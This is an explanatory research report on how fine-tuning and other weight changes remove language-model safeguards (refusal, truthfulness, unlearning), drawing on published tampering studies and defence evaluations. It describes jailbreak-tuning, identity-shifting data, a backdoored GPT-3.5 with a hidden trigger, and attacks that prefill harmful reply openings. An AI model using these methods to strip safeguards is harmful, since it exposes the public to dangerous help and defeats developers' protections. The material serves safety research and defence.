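# Removal of several safeguards at once by one modification of model weights

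## Safeguards stored in a model's weights, and what it means for them to fail together

Nearly all of what a large language model can do is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Developers also use training to make the model safer. They teach it to decline harmful requests, they try to make its statements true, and some train it to lose knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. These safeguards are stored in the weights, unlike filters and monitors, which run outside the model. Because the safeguards share the same weights, one change to the weights can damage several of them. Researchers have made many such changes, some hostile and some routine, and measured the effects on the safeguards. They mostly measured one safeguard at a time, so it is unclear how often safeguards fail together.

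### How the safeguards get into the weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains how developers build these models. A neural network passes information through layers of connected nodes, and a weight is the strength of one connection. Whenever the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake a little less likely. Developers do not write rules for grammar or chemistry. The number in a model's name often gives the count of weights, so Zephyr-7B has about 7 billion and Yi-34B about 34 billion.

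A model is first pre-trained on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly, because it has only learned to continue a text plausibly. Post-training then turns it into a chat model. Developers train it on sample conversations, then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and training adjusts the chat model's weights to favour answers that the second model rates highly.

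Refusal (the trained tendency to decline harmful requests) comes out of this same process. Raters choose a polite refusal, or sample conversations contain one, when a user asks for help with something like a burglary, and the updates make that response more probable. Refusal is a pattern in the same weights that produce the helpful answers, so the finished model has no separate refusal component that an engineer could point to or lock.

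Truthfulness is a less clear case, because much of it comes from pre-training. A base model learns both facts and popular errors from its training text. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that the training text makes likely. They suggested that fine-tuning with a goal other than imitating web text would reduce such falsehoods more than building bigger models would. Size has since helped a good deal, however. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared 27 models and found that factual accuracy was strongly correlated with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87). A change to the weights that makes a model less truthful may therefore have weakened a trained habit of answering carefully, or it may have destroyed knowledge.

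Unlearning goes the other way and tries to take something out. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, define its aim as a model that no longer shows the chosen knowledge or behaviour while its performance on everything else stays put. The best-known method for dangerous knowledge comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and it has a simple structure. Training minimises a sum of two terms,

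$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The forget term pushes the model's activations (the internal values it computes while reading) away from their usual values on hazardous text. The retain term penalises any drift from the original model's activations on harmless text, and $\alpha$ sets how strong that penalty is. In the first version of the paper, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where blind guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply.

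To test whether the knowledge was gone, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers off the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would draw out the answer succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. Neither test altered the weights, though. Barez and colleagues hold that methods relying on fine-tuning typically mask capabilities and leave most of the underlying mechanisms in place. If they are right, unlearning works more like refusal, suppressing knowledge more than removing it.

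### Who changes weights, and why

Companies that keep their weights private can add protections around the model, such as classifiers that block harmful inputs and outputs. These protections do little once the weights are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch off an outside filter, and that the developer cannot recall the copies. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. The safeguards in the weights are therefore most of the protection an open-weight model has, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses their ability to survive hostile fine-tuning as its standard.

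Plenty of people change weights with no hostile purpose at all. Four kinds of change matter here.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. A firm might fine-tune a model on its own support tickets, or a hospital on radiology images, because this costs far less than training from scratch. Researchers have fine-tuned models with as few as 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data is usually called benign fine-tuning. Some companies sell fine-tuning of models whose weights they keep private, so it is not limited to open-weight models.

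Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. Developers often release weights as 16-bit numbers. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at that precision and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop. Hobbyists quantize models to run them at home, and companies do it to serve more users per chip.

Pruning sets a chosen share of a model's weights to zero, usually those that seem to contribute least. Engineers prune to make a model smaller or faster, for instance to run it on a phone, though the gain depends on software that can skip the zeros.

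Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, most simply by averaging them. It generally needs models descended from the same base model. People who share models online use merging to combine skills, such as coding and storytelling, without paying for more training. A related technique uses a task vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it came from. Researchers can add a task vector to a model to give it a skill. Barez and colleagues list subtracting one as a method of unlearning, so arithmetic on weights can also add a safeguard.

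Any change to weights or activations that weakens a safeguard counts as tampering, whether intentional or not. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They also expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the resources needed to remove them.

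### What the standard tests score

Three tests recur throughout the research, one for each safeguard.

StrongREJECT measures compliance with harmful requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, among them violence, disinformation and illegal goods. A language model acts as grader. It records whether the reply was a refusal (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing the reply was, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

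$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0. A reply that complies, with 0.75 for specificity and 0.5 for being convincing, scores 0.625. The score therefore mixes willingness with competence, and a model that has lost both will score low. StrongREJECT grades quality because earlier tests often counted any reply without a refusal as a successful attack. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 replies, a search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the StrongREJECT grader was off by 0.01 on average.

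TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, which Lin and colleagues wrote to draw out common misconceptions. For example, when asked about habitual knuckle-cracking, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that it may cause arthritis. An answer counts as truthful if it doesn't assert anything false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would get a perfect truthfulness score. For this reason, the full test also rates how informative the answers are. In 2021 the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and a human with internet access on 94%. By 2025 most leading models did well on such tests. Because evasive answers count as truthful, a change that only makes a model less evasive, and so less likely to refuse, can lower its truthfulness score even though its knowledge is intact.

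None of this measures lying, which Ren and colleagues define as saying something the speaker doesn't believe with the intent that the listener accept it. Accuracy is whether the belief matches the facts. A model that repeats a myth it learned from its training text is inaccurate but not dishonest, yet TruthfulQA still marks it down. Because "belief" is a contentious word for a language model, Ren and colleagues use it to mean the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a falsehood. Their test, MASK, compares a model's answer under pressure to mislead with its answers when the question is put neutrally several times. Of the ten models whose lying rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. These models date from early 2025, but the more lasting result is that accuracy improved with training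 compute while honesty tended to get worse. Studies of modified weights rarely measure honesty in this sense, so a finding of lost "honesty" usually means lost truthfulness.

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge. The version published by Li and colleagues has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, gives the split as 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that leads to or is closely related to dangerous knowledge, because publishing questions on the dangerous knowledge itself would be hazardous. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy, the team held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. The models' accuracy on these was similar to their accuracy on the public set, both before and after unlearning. A low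 score suggests that a model lacks what a malicious user would need, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger because building a weapon takes more than recalling facts.

Damage to safeguards raises a model's scores on StrongREJECT and WMDP and lowers its score on TruthfulQA. A model too damaged to produce coherent text can still look safe on two of these tests, because gibberish scores 0 on StrongREJECT and about 25% on WMDP. Careful studies therefore also run a general test such as MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, to check that the modified model still works.

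### Why joint failure matters

Safety engineers in fields such as nuclear power rely on defence in depth, stacking several imperfect protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once. AI developers have adopted the idea. Li and colleagues argue for unlearning as a second layer of protection, because a model whose refusals are bypassed would still lack the dangerous knowledge.

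The argument depends on how the failures are related. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten protections that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that either all ten protections fail or none do, the probability is 0.1, the same as with a single protection.

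Real cases probably lie in between. For two layers with the same failure probability $p$ and a correlation $r$ between their failures, the definition of correlation gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

The first term is the probability that both layers fail if they are independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. With $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$, the probability is $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$, compared with 0.01 for independent layers. When the first layer fails, the second also fails 55% of the time, instead of 10%.

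Refusal and unlearning fit this description well, since both restrict access to the same dangerous information. Truthfulness fits it less well, because a less truthful model doesn't reveal hazardous knowledge more readily. Losing truthfulness along with refusal is better described as wider damage than as the loss of a backup. Someone with the skill and intent to strip a safeguard pushes $p$ toward 1 for each layer, and correlation then hardly matters. Correlation matters most when a firm fine-tunes or quantizes a model for ordinary reasons and never checks what else has changed.

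Estimating $r$ requires testing each safeguard on a single modified copy of a model and comparing the scores with those from before the change. This can reveal a joint failure, the loss of two or more safeguards in one modified model. Experiments on separate models can show only a shared exposure, in which the same kind of change can defeat both safeguards. For example, one team might fine-tune a chat model and find that it stops refusing, while another fine-tunes a different model that has undergone unlearning and finds that the hazardous knowledge comes back.

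Measuring how often a change breaks each safeguard separately can leave wide uncertainty about how often it breaks both, or very little. If a change breaks refusal in half of all cases and unlearning in half, it could break both in anywhere from none to half of cases. If it breaks each in 90% of cases, it must break both in 80% to 90%, so the separate experiments nearly settle the question. This reasoning works only if both rates apply to the same models and the same strength of change. Separate studies rarely match on either, since each team picks its own model, data and settings.

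## Small fine-tuning runs and the loss of refusal

In October 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that a small fine-tuning run can remove one safeguard, a model's refusal of harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave a little further training to two chat models that had refused nearly every such request. These were Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI kept private but which customers could fine-tune by uploading examples. Both models are long out of date, but researchers have since got much the same result on newer ones.

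### The 2023 experiments

To measure refusal, Qi and colleagues collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that got a 5.

The fine-tuning runs used three kinds of data. The openly harmful data consisted of 10, 50 or 100 harmful instructions, each with an answer that complied. The identity-shifting data consisted of ten non-toxic conversations that trained the model to present itself as an assistant that always obeys. The benign data came from three public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain ordinary instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images.

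| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | Llama-2-7B-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
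| LLaVA-Instruct (benign) | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

(These are harmfulness rates. The identity-shifting row gives the highest rate among several lengths of training.)

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples removed most of its refusals and cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning Llama on the same examples took five weight updates. The training examples did not overlap with the test instructions, so the models had generalised to many kinds of harmful request rather than memorising answers.

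Fine-tuning on the identity-shifting data weakened refusal about as much. Qi and colleagues tested both models with the same system prompt telling them to obey, before and after fine-tuning. Beforehand, neither model gave any replies that received the top harmfulness score, so the training must have caused the change.

Fine-tuning on benign data weakened refusal less, but the loss was still substantial. After one pass through Alpaca with Meta's recommended settings, the number of Llama's replies with the top harmfulness score rose from 1 to 53 out of 330. More aggressive settings generally weakened refusal further. The benign-data result is the most worrying in the table for a firm with no hostile purpose, because nothing in the data would give it a reason to check whether the model still refuses.

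Companies that sell fine-tuning can inspect the data customers upload, but OpenAI's screening let through all 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. GPT-4, used as a grader, identified all 100 as harmful, though neither it nor any other tool the team tried flagged the identity-shifting data. The team told OpenAI about the results before publishing, so the screening may have improved since. Testing the fine-tuned model can also miss harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a hidden trigger, and it gave replies with the highest harmfulness score to 4.2% of test instructions without the trigger and 63.3% with it.

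### Why so little training is enough

Refusal training comes late and makes a fairly small adjustment to the weights, using thousands or millions of examples where pre-training used billions or trillions. The model keeps the knowledge needed to answer a harmful request, so someone who wants to undo refusal doesn't have to teach it anything new. Qi and colleagues concluded from the five-update run on Llama that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes".

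Fine-tuning also gives the model no reason to keep refusing. It looks for a change to the weights, $\Delta\theta$, that makes the wanted answers more probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid x_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the finished chat model, $x_i$ is the prompt in example $i$, and $a_i$ is the answer the trainer wants. The sum runs over only the $m$ new examples, and ordinary fine-tuning has no equivalent of the retain term used in unlearning. A model with billions of weights can fit ten examples in very many ways, only some of which preserve refusal, and the objective does not distinguish between them.

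That explains why refusal could drift, but not why it should drift downward on harmless data. A little calculus helps. Call the fine-tuning loss above $L$, and let $R$ be the model's refusal loss, which is low when the model reliably declines harmful requests. Each training step moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ against the gradient of $L$ (the list of rates at which $L$ rises as each weight increases). To a first approximation, the refusal loss then changes by

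$$\Delta R \approx -\eta \, \nabla R \cdot \nabla L.$$

If the gradients of the fine-tuning loss and the refusal loss point in broadly similar directions, a fine-tuning step also strengthens refusal. If they are at right angles, refusal does not change, and if they conflict, the refusal loss goes up. Openly harmful examples conflict because they reward the answers that safety training penalised. Benign instruction data can also conflict. Its examples repeatedly show the assistant doing what the user asks, so the updates favour complying, and few if any examples teach the model when to refuse.

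Qi and colleagues hypothesize that benign fine-tuning can reduce refusal because the model forgets its earlier training or because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. The gradient argument explains the second hypothesis in more detail, but it is an inference from how training works, not something they measured.

One of Qi and colleagues' experiments does fit this explanation. When they mixed examples of refusal into the fine-tuning data, so that the objective rewarded refusing, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost less of its refusal behavior. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 500 to the Alpaca data lowered it from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 gave no further improvement (22.1%). Refusal never returned to its original level. Qi and colleagues expected this because the original training used human feedback and theirs used only sample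 answers.

After fine-tuning on benign data, both models lost more of their refusals for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, and this held across the datasets. The cause could be gaps in the safety training or a bias in the pre-training text. Either way, a few spot checks on violent requests, for example, could miss most of the damage. The concentration of refusal in the first few tokens of a reply probably also contributes to the losses.

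### A search for the worst case

Results from two models under a few training settings do not show whether some other model would resist fine-tuning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. These included base models, chat models, and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

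Each model underwent nine kinds of tampering. Two used benign data; one updated all the weights, and the other trained only a small set of added ones (a method called LoRA, which takes less compute). Three used openly harmful data, with the same two methods plus a multilingual version. Three more were types of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful training data with tricks from jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusal). The ninth altered the model's internal activations as it ran, without changing the weights.

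For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations. The team kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, provided that the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than 10% of its original value. For example, a model that started at 0.45 would have to stay above about 0.40.

All 21 models had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Among the models of 7 to 8 billion weights without special defences, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning with a prompt style known as "competing objectives" produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, but the result did not depend on that method, since all six kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84. Altering activations had a comparatively mild effect on the larger models in this group.

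The two benign methods also raised harmfulness with little loss of ability. For the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmfulness averaged 0.35 across the two. However, the search looked for the most damaging way to fine-tune on harmless data, which a real firm would not do. Qi and colleagues used recommended or default settings for their main benign runs, so their figures are a better guide to what happens by accident, though they come from much older models.

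The 10% cap matters because a badly damaged model can apparently still write confident wrong answers that score well on StrongREJECT. When Hossain and colleagues removed the cap and maximised only the StrongREJECT score, full fine-tuning on harmful data cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. The resulting model scored as very harmful but would be of little use to someone trying to build a weapon. Even relaxing the cap to 20% raised StrongREJECT scores, most noticeably for two of the smaller Qwen3 models.

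The cap also rules out general collapse as the cause of the lost refusals. Harsh enough fine-tuning will wreck everything a model can do, including refusal, but the selected models kept at least 90% of their MMLU-Pro accuracy. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for other abilities here. When accuracy on it fell by 10% or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases.

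### Post-training, size and the starting point

Hossain and colleagues found that Qwen3 chat models resisted tampering better than the base models they came from, but Llama-3 chat models did not, despite their safety training. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores after malicious tampering, as graded by a small model that the team used to check its main grader, GPT-4o-mini. The small model's scores were lower overall but showed the same pattern.

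| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

StrongREJECT multiplies willingness by quality, so the team looked at the two separately. The tampered Llama chat models refused about as often as the tampered base models but wrote better answers, which raised their scores. The tampered Qwen3 chat models refused somewhat more often than their base versions and also wrote worse answers, so surviving refusal explains only part of their lower scores. The worst-case differences were also modest. On the main grader, the Qwen3-4B chat model scored 0.85 and its base version scored 0.89.

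Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.90 for harmfulness after tampering, among the highest results in the study. But it had already scored 0.64 before tampering, so there was less refusal to remove.

The larger models tested were no more resistant than the smaller ones. In a smaller set of runs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the smaller Qwen3 model. Hossain and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and they tried only one or two attacks on each model. Larger models may score higher partly because they write better answers once they comply.

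### Defences trained into the weights

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusal harder to remove. For open-weight models, only those built in before release are useful. Some simulate attacks during safety training to teach the model to keep refusing afterward. Others disrupt the internal activations that lead to harmful answers.

The five specially trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct did little better than the undefended model. Contrastive representation learning (CRL), which trains the model to separate harmful from harmless activations, lowered the average score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Against malicious attacks, the CRL version scored 0.85, the same as the undefended model.

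TAR, which simulates tampering during training, lowered the worst case by 0.12, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and accuracy was 0.24 with a more forgiving grader. How well TAR seems to work also depends on the grader. On the small grader, its average score after malicious tampering was 0.41, against 0.76 for the undefended model. This looks like a success, though the loss of ability may account for part of the difference.

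Hossain and colleagues also defended three models themselves, applying seven defences to each of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and attacked all 21 resulting models. Four of the seven defences left average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others nearly destroyed the Llama models' general ability, with MMLU-Pro scores falling to between 0.07 and 0.09, and the attacks still raised average harmfulness to 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but did not reduce it on the other two models.

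The defences did better against a weaker attack, a short run on data of which only 2% was harmful. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The same tuned defences failed against the full-strength attack, with scores of 0.82 or higher. They could still be worth having for a firm whose training data contains a few bad examples by accident, since that situation is closer to the weak attack than the strong one. But they don't stop highly motivated attackers, who are the main concern according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report says many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards.

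Such methods have generally done poorly in outside tests. Papers that propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues in which the best result under independent attack was several hundred steps. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make open-weight models resistant.

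### The safeguards these studies leave out

Both studies measured refusal. Qi and colleagues scored replies to harmful instructions, and Hossain and colleagues reported StrongREJECT scores along with MMLU-Pro, which tests ability rather than a safeguard. Neither set of results shows whether the fine-tuned models became less truthful or whether hazardous knowledge came back after unlearning. Hossain and colleagues say that they did not study safeguards based on ignorance, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

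The malicious attacks nearly always broke refusal, so a WMDP or TruthfulQA score for the tampered copies that Hossain and colleagues selected would nearly settle whether another safeguard was lost too. Benign fine-tuning is harder to judge because it removes refusal only partly, and by an amount that varies with the dataset. Another safeguard could easily be lost along with refusal or independently of it.

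### What developers test before they publish weights

Developers are well placed to run such tests, and the best-known example comes from OpenAI. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have slightly increased the biological capability available to the public, but the team judged that it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

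That is a sensible test of the damage a hostile user could do, since a developer that expects refusal to fail needs to know what the model can do without it. But the reported comparison covers only capability in two fields. It does not show which safeguards survived or cover customers who fine-tune the model on harmless data.

Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Their paper first appeared in 2025, so the claim may not cover later models. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, list the erosion of safeguards by benign fine-tuning as an accident risk, alongside deliberate misuse. They add that developers can't push a fix to everyone who has built on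 a flawed open model, because each downstream user must choose to adopt it.

Meta published two sets of weights in 2026. Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-weight model small enough for a home computer. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, its model card, covers refusal of harmful requests, privacy, safe behaviour when the model acts as an agent, and chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. According to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta evaluated the model against its own standards for open weights before releasing it.

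Muse Spark Open followed in October. It has 816 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the largest model that Hossain and colleagues attacked. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta reported that it had given the model additional safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model had strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. Meta referred readers to a model card for the detailed results and promised a full evaluation report. It also invited developers to fine-tune the model for their own purposes and named software for doing so, but the announcement mentions no test of a fine-tuned copy.

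## Refusal that depends on the first few tokens of a reply

A few training examples can undo refusal partly because refusal training changes so little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with the base models they came from. On harmful requests, the two differed mainly in the first few tokens of the reply, a pattern the researchers called shallow safety alignment. Some of them had also run the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, and both studies used the same 330 harmful instructions and the same scoring.

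### Tokens and a toy example

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the request and the reply so far. The software running the model adds one of the likelier tokens to the reply and repeats the process. The model doesn't revise earlier tokens, so each new token has to fit the ones before it. In ordinary English, the most natural continuation is a refusal after "I cannot" and an answer after a cheerful agreement to help.

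To give a harmful answer, then, a model has to get past the opening without refusing and then keep going:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = \bigl(1 - P(\text{refuses at the opening})\bigr) \times P(\text{continues once past it}).$$

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in its first few tokens with probability 0.99 and, if it gets past them without refusing, continues a harmful answer with probability 0.9. It gives a harmful answer with probability $0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009$, so it looks very safe in an ordinary test. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusing at the opening to 0.30 and changes nothing else, the probability of a harmful answer rises 70-fold, to $0.70 \times 0.9 = 0.63$. Someone who can write the first words of the reply for the model can raise it to 0.9 without any fine-tuning.

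### Where chat models and base models differ

The numbers in the example are invented, but Qi and colleagues measured something similar to each part of it. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and Google's Gemma-7B chat model began with "I am unable" for 96.7%.

To see how far into a reply the safety training reaches, the team paired each instruction with a harmful answer, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its refusals. At each token of these answers, they compared the next-token probabilities of the chat model with those of the base model, using a measure called the KL divergence:

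$$D = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}.$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. $D$ is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows when the chat model gives high probability to tokens that the base model makes unlikely. For example, suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, one that begins a compliant reply and one that begins a refusal, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the chat model gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the divergence is about 2.2 (using natural logarithms). If it gives them 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is about 0.002.

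For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. But chat training also changes a model's tone and format, and those differences may show up early too. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same decline over the length of a reply in settings unrelated to safety. The divergence alone therefore can't show that the chat model's safety depends on the early tokens.

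Two other experiments get closer to that. In the first, the team made the base models open their replies with a refusal phrase. Without one, the Llama base model gave a harmful answer to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With one of five short refusal phrases, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rates most for both models. A base model's training text contains many refusals, so the model can complete one convincingly, and safety training can get most of its effect just by making the opening phrase likely.

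The second experiment did the reverse and started the chat model's reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time after 5 tokens, 51.5% after 10 and 57.0% after 40. The model refused nearly everything when it chose its own opening, so most of its protection was at the start of the reply. But the rate levelled off well short of 100%, so the 0.9 in the toy example overstates how much resistance disappears after the opening.

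### What fine-tuning does to the opening

The loss in ordinary fine-tuning is a sum over tokens, each contributing $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives the target token. If the target token starts a harmful answer and the model gives it probability 0.01, it contributes 4.6 to the loss. A later token with probability 0.9 contributes 0.1. Training pushes on a token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, so the push is about ten times stronger on the first token than on the later one. Fine-tuning on harmful answers therefore acts most strongly at the point where refusal happens.

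When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 openly harmful examples from the 2023 experiments, the loss and the gradients were largest at the first few tokens. The fine-tuned model also differed most from the original at those positions. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Benign data also produced large gradients at the opening, for a reason that has little to do with safety. Chat training makes a model very confident about polite openings such as an offer to help. Many fine-tuning datasets start directly with the answer, so the model gives the first tokens a low probability and gets a large correction there. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that this correction also disturbs refusal openings. Harmfulness rose early in training, which fits this hypothesis. On a dataset for turning questions into database queries,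 it reached 13.6% after 10 updates and only 14.9% after more than 600. On a dataset for summarising conversations, it reached 22.1% after 10 updates and 25.5% by the end.

This is a third possible explanation for why models lose refusal when trained on harmless data, alongside forgetting and the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Unlike the other two, it implies that a gentler start to training should prevent much of the damage, because most of it would come in the first few updates. The team's own tests of remedies support this.

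### Two remedies

The first remedy trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues built examples in which a reply starts with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. These replies read unnaturally, and the researchers note that human trainers would be unlikely to write them. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples and on ordinary requests paired with the model's original answers, which kept its behavior on harmless tasks from drifting.

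After this training, the divergence from the base model was much higher at later tokens. The attack that starts the reply with 40 tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. An automated search for a string that defeats refusal succeeded on 18.4% of the instructions, down from 36.5%. Trying many different sampling settings and keeping the worst reply succeeded on 11.3%, down from 54.9%. General quality fell slightly, with the win rate against a reference model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

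The second remedy leaves the model alone and changes the fine-tuning loss. It multiplies the usual push on each token by a weight,

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{now}}(y_t)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $y_t$ is the token that the trainer wants at position $t$. At the start of fine-tuning the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. As the wanted token becomes more probable than it was in the original model, the weight shrinks, at a speed set by $\beta_t$. Qi and colleagues used 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for everything after the fifth. If a token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.05, its weight is about 0.08 in the protected positions and 0.92 in the later ones. The model can therefore learn new content but can't easily learn a new way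 of opening.

The table shows the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on six kinds of data, with neither remedy and with each one alone. Before fine-tuning, the model's rate was 1.7% or less in every case.

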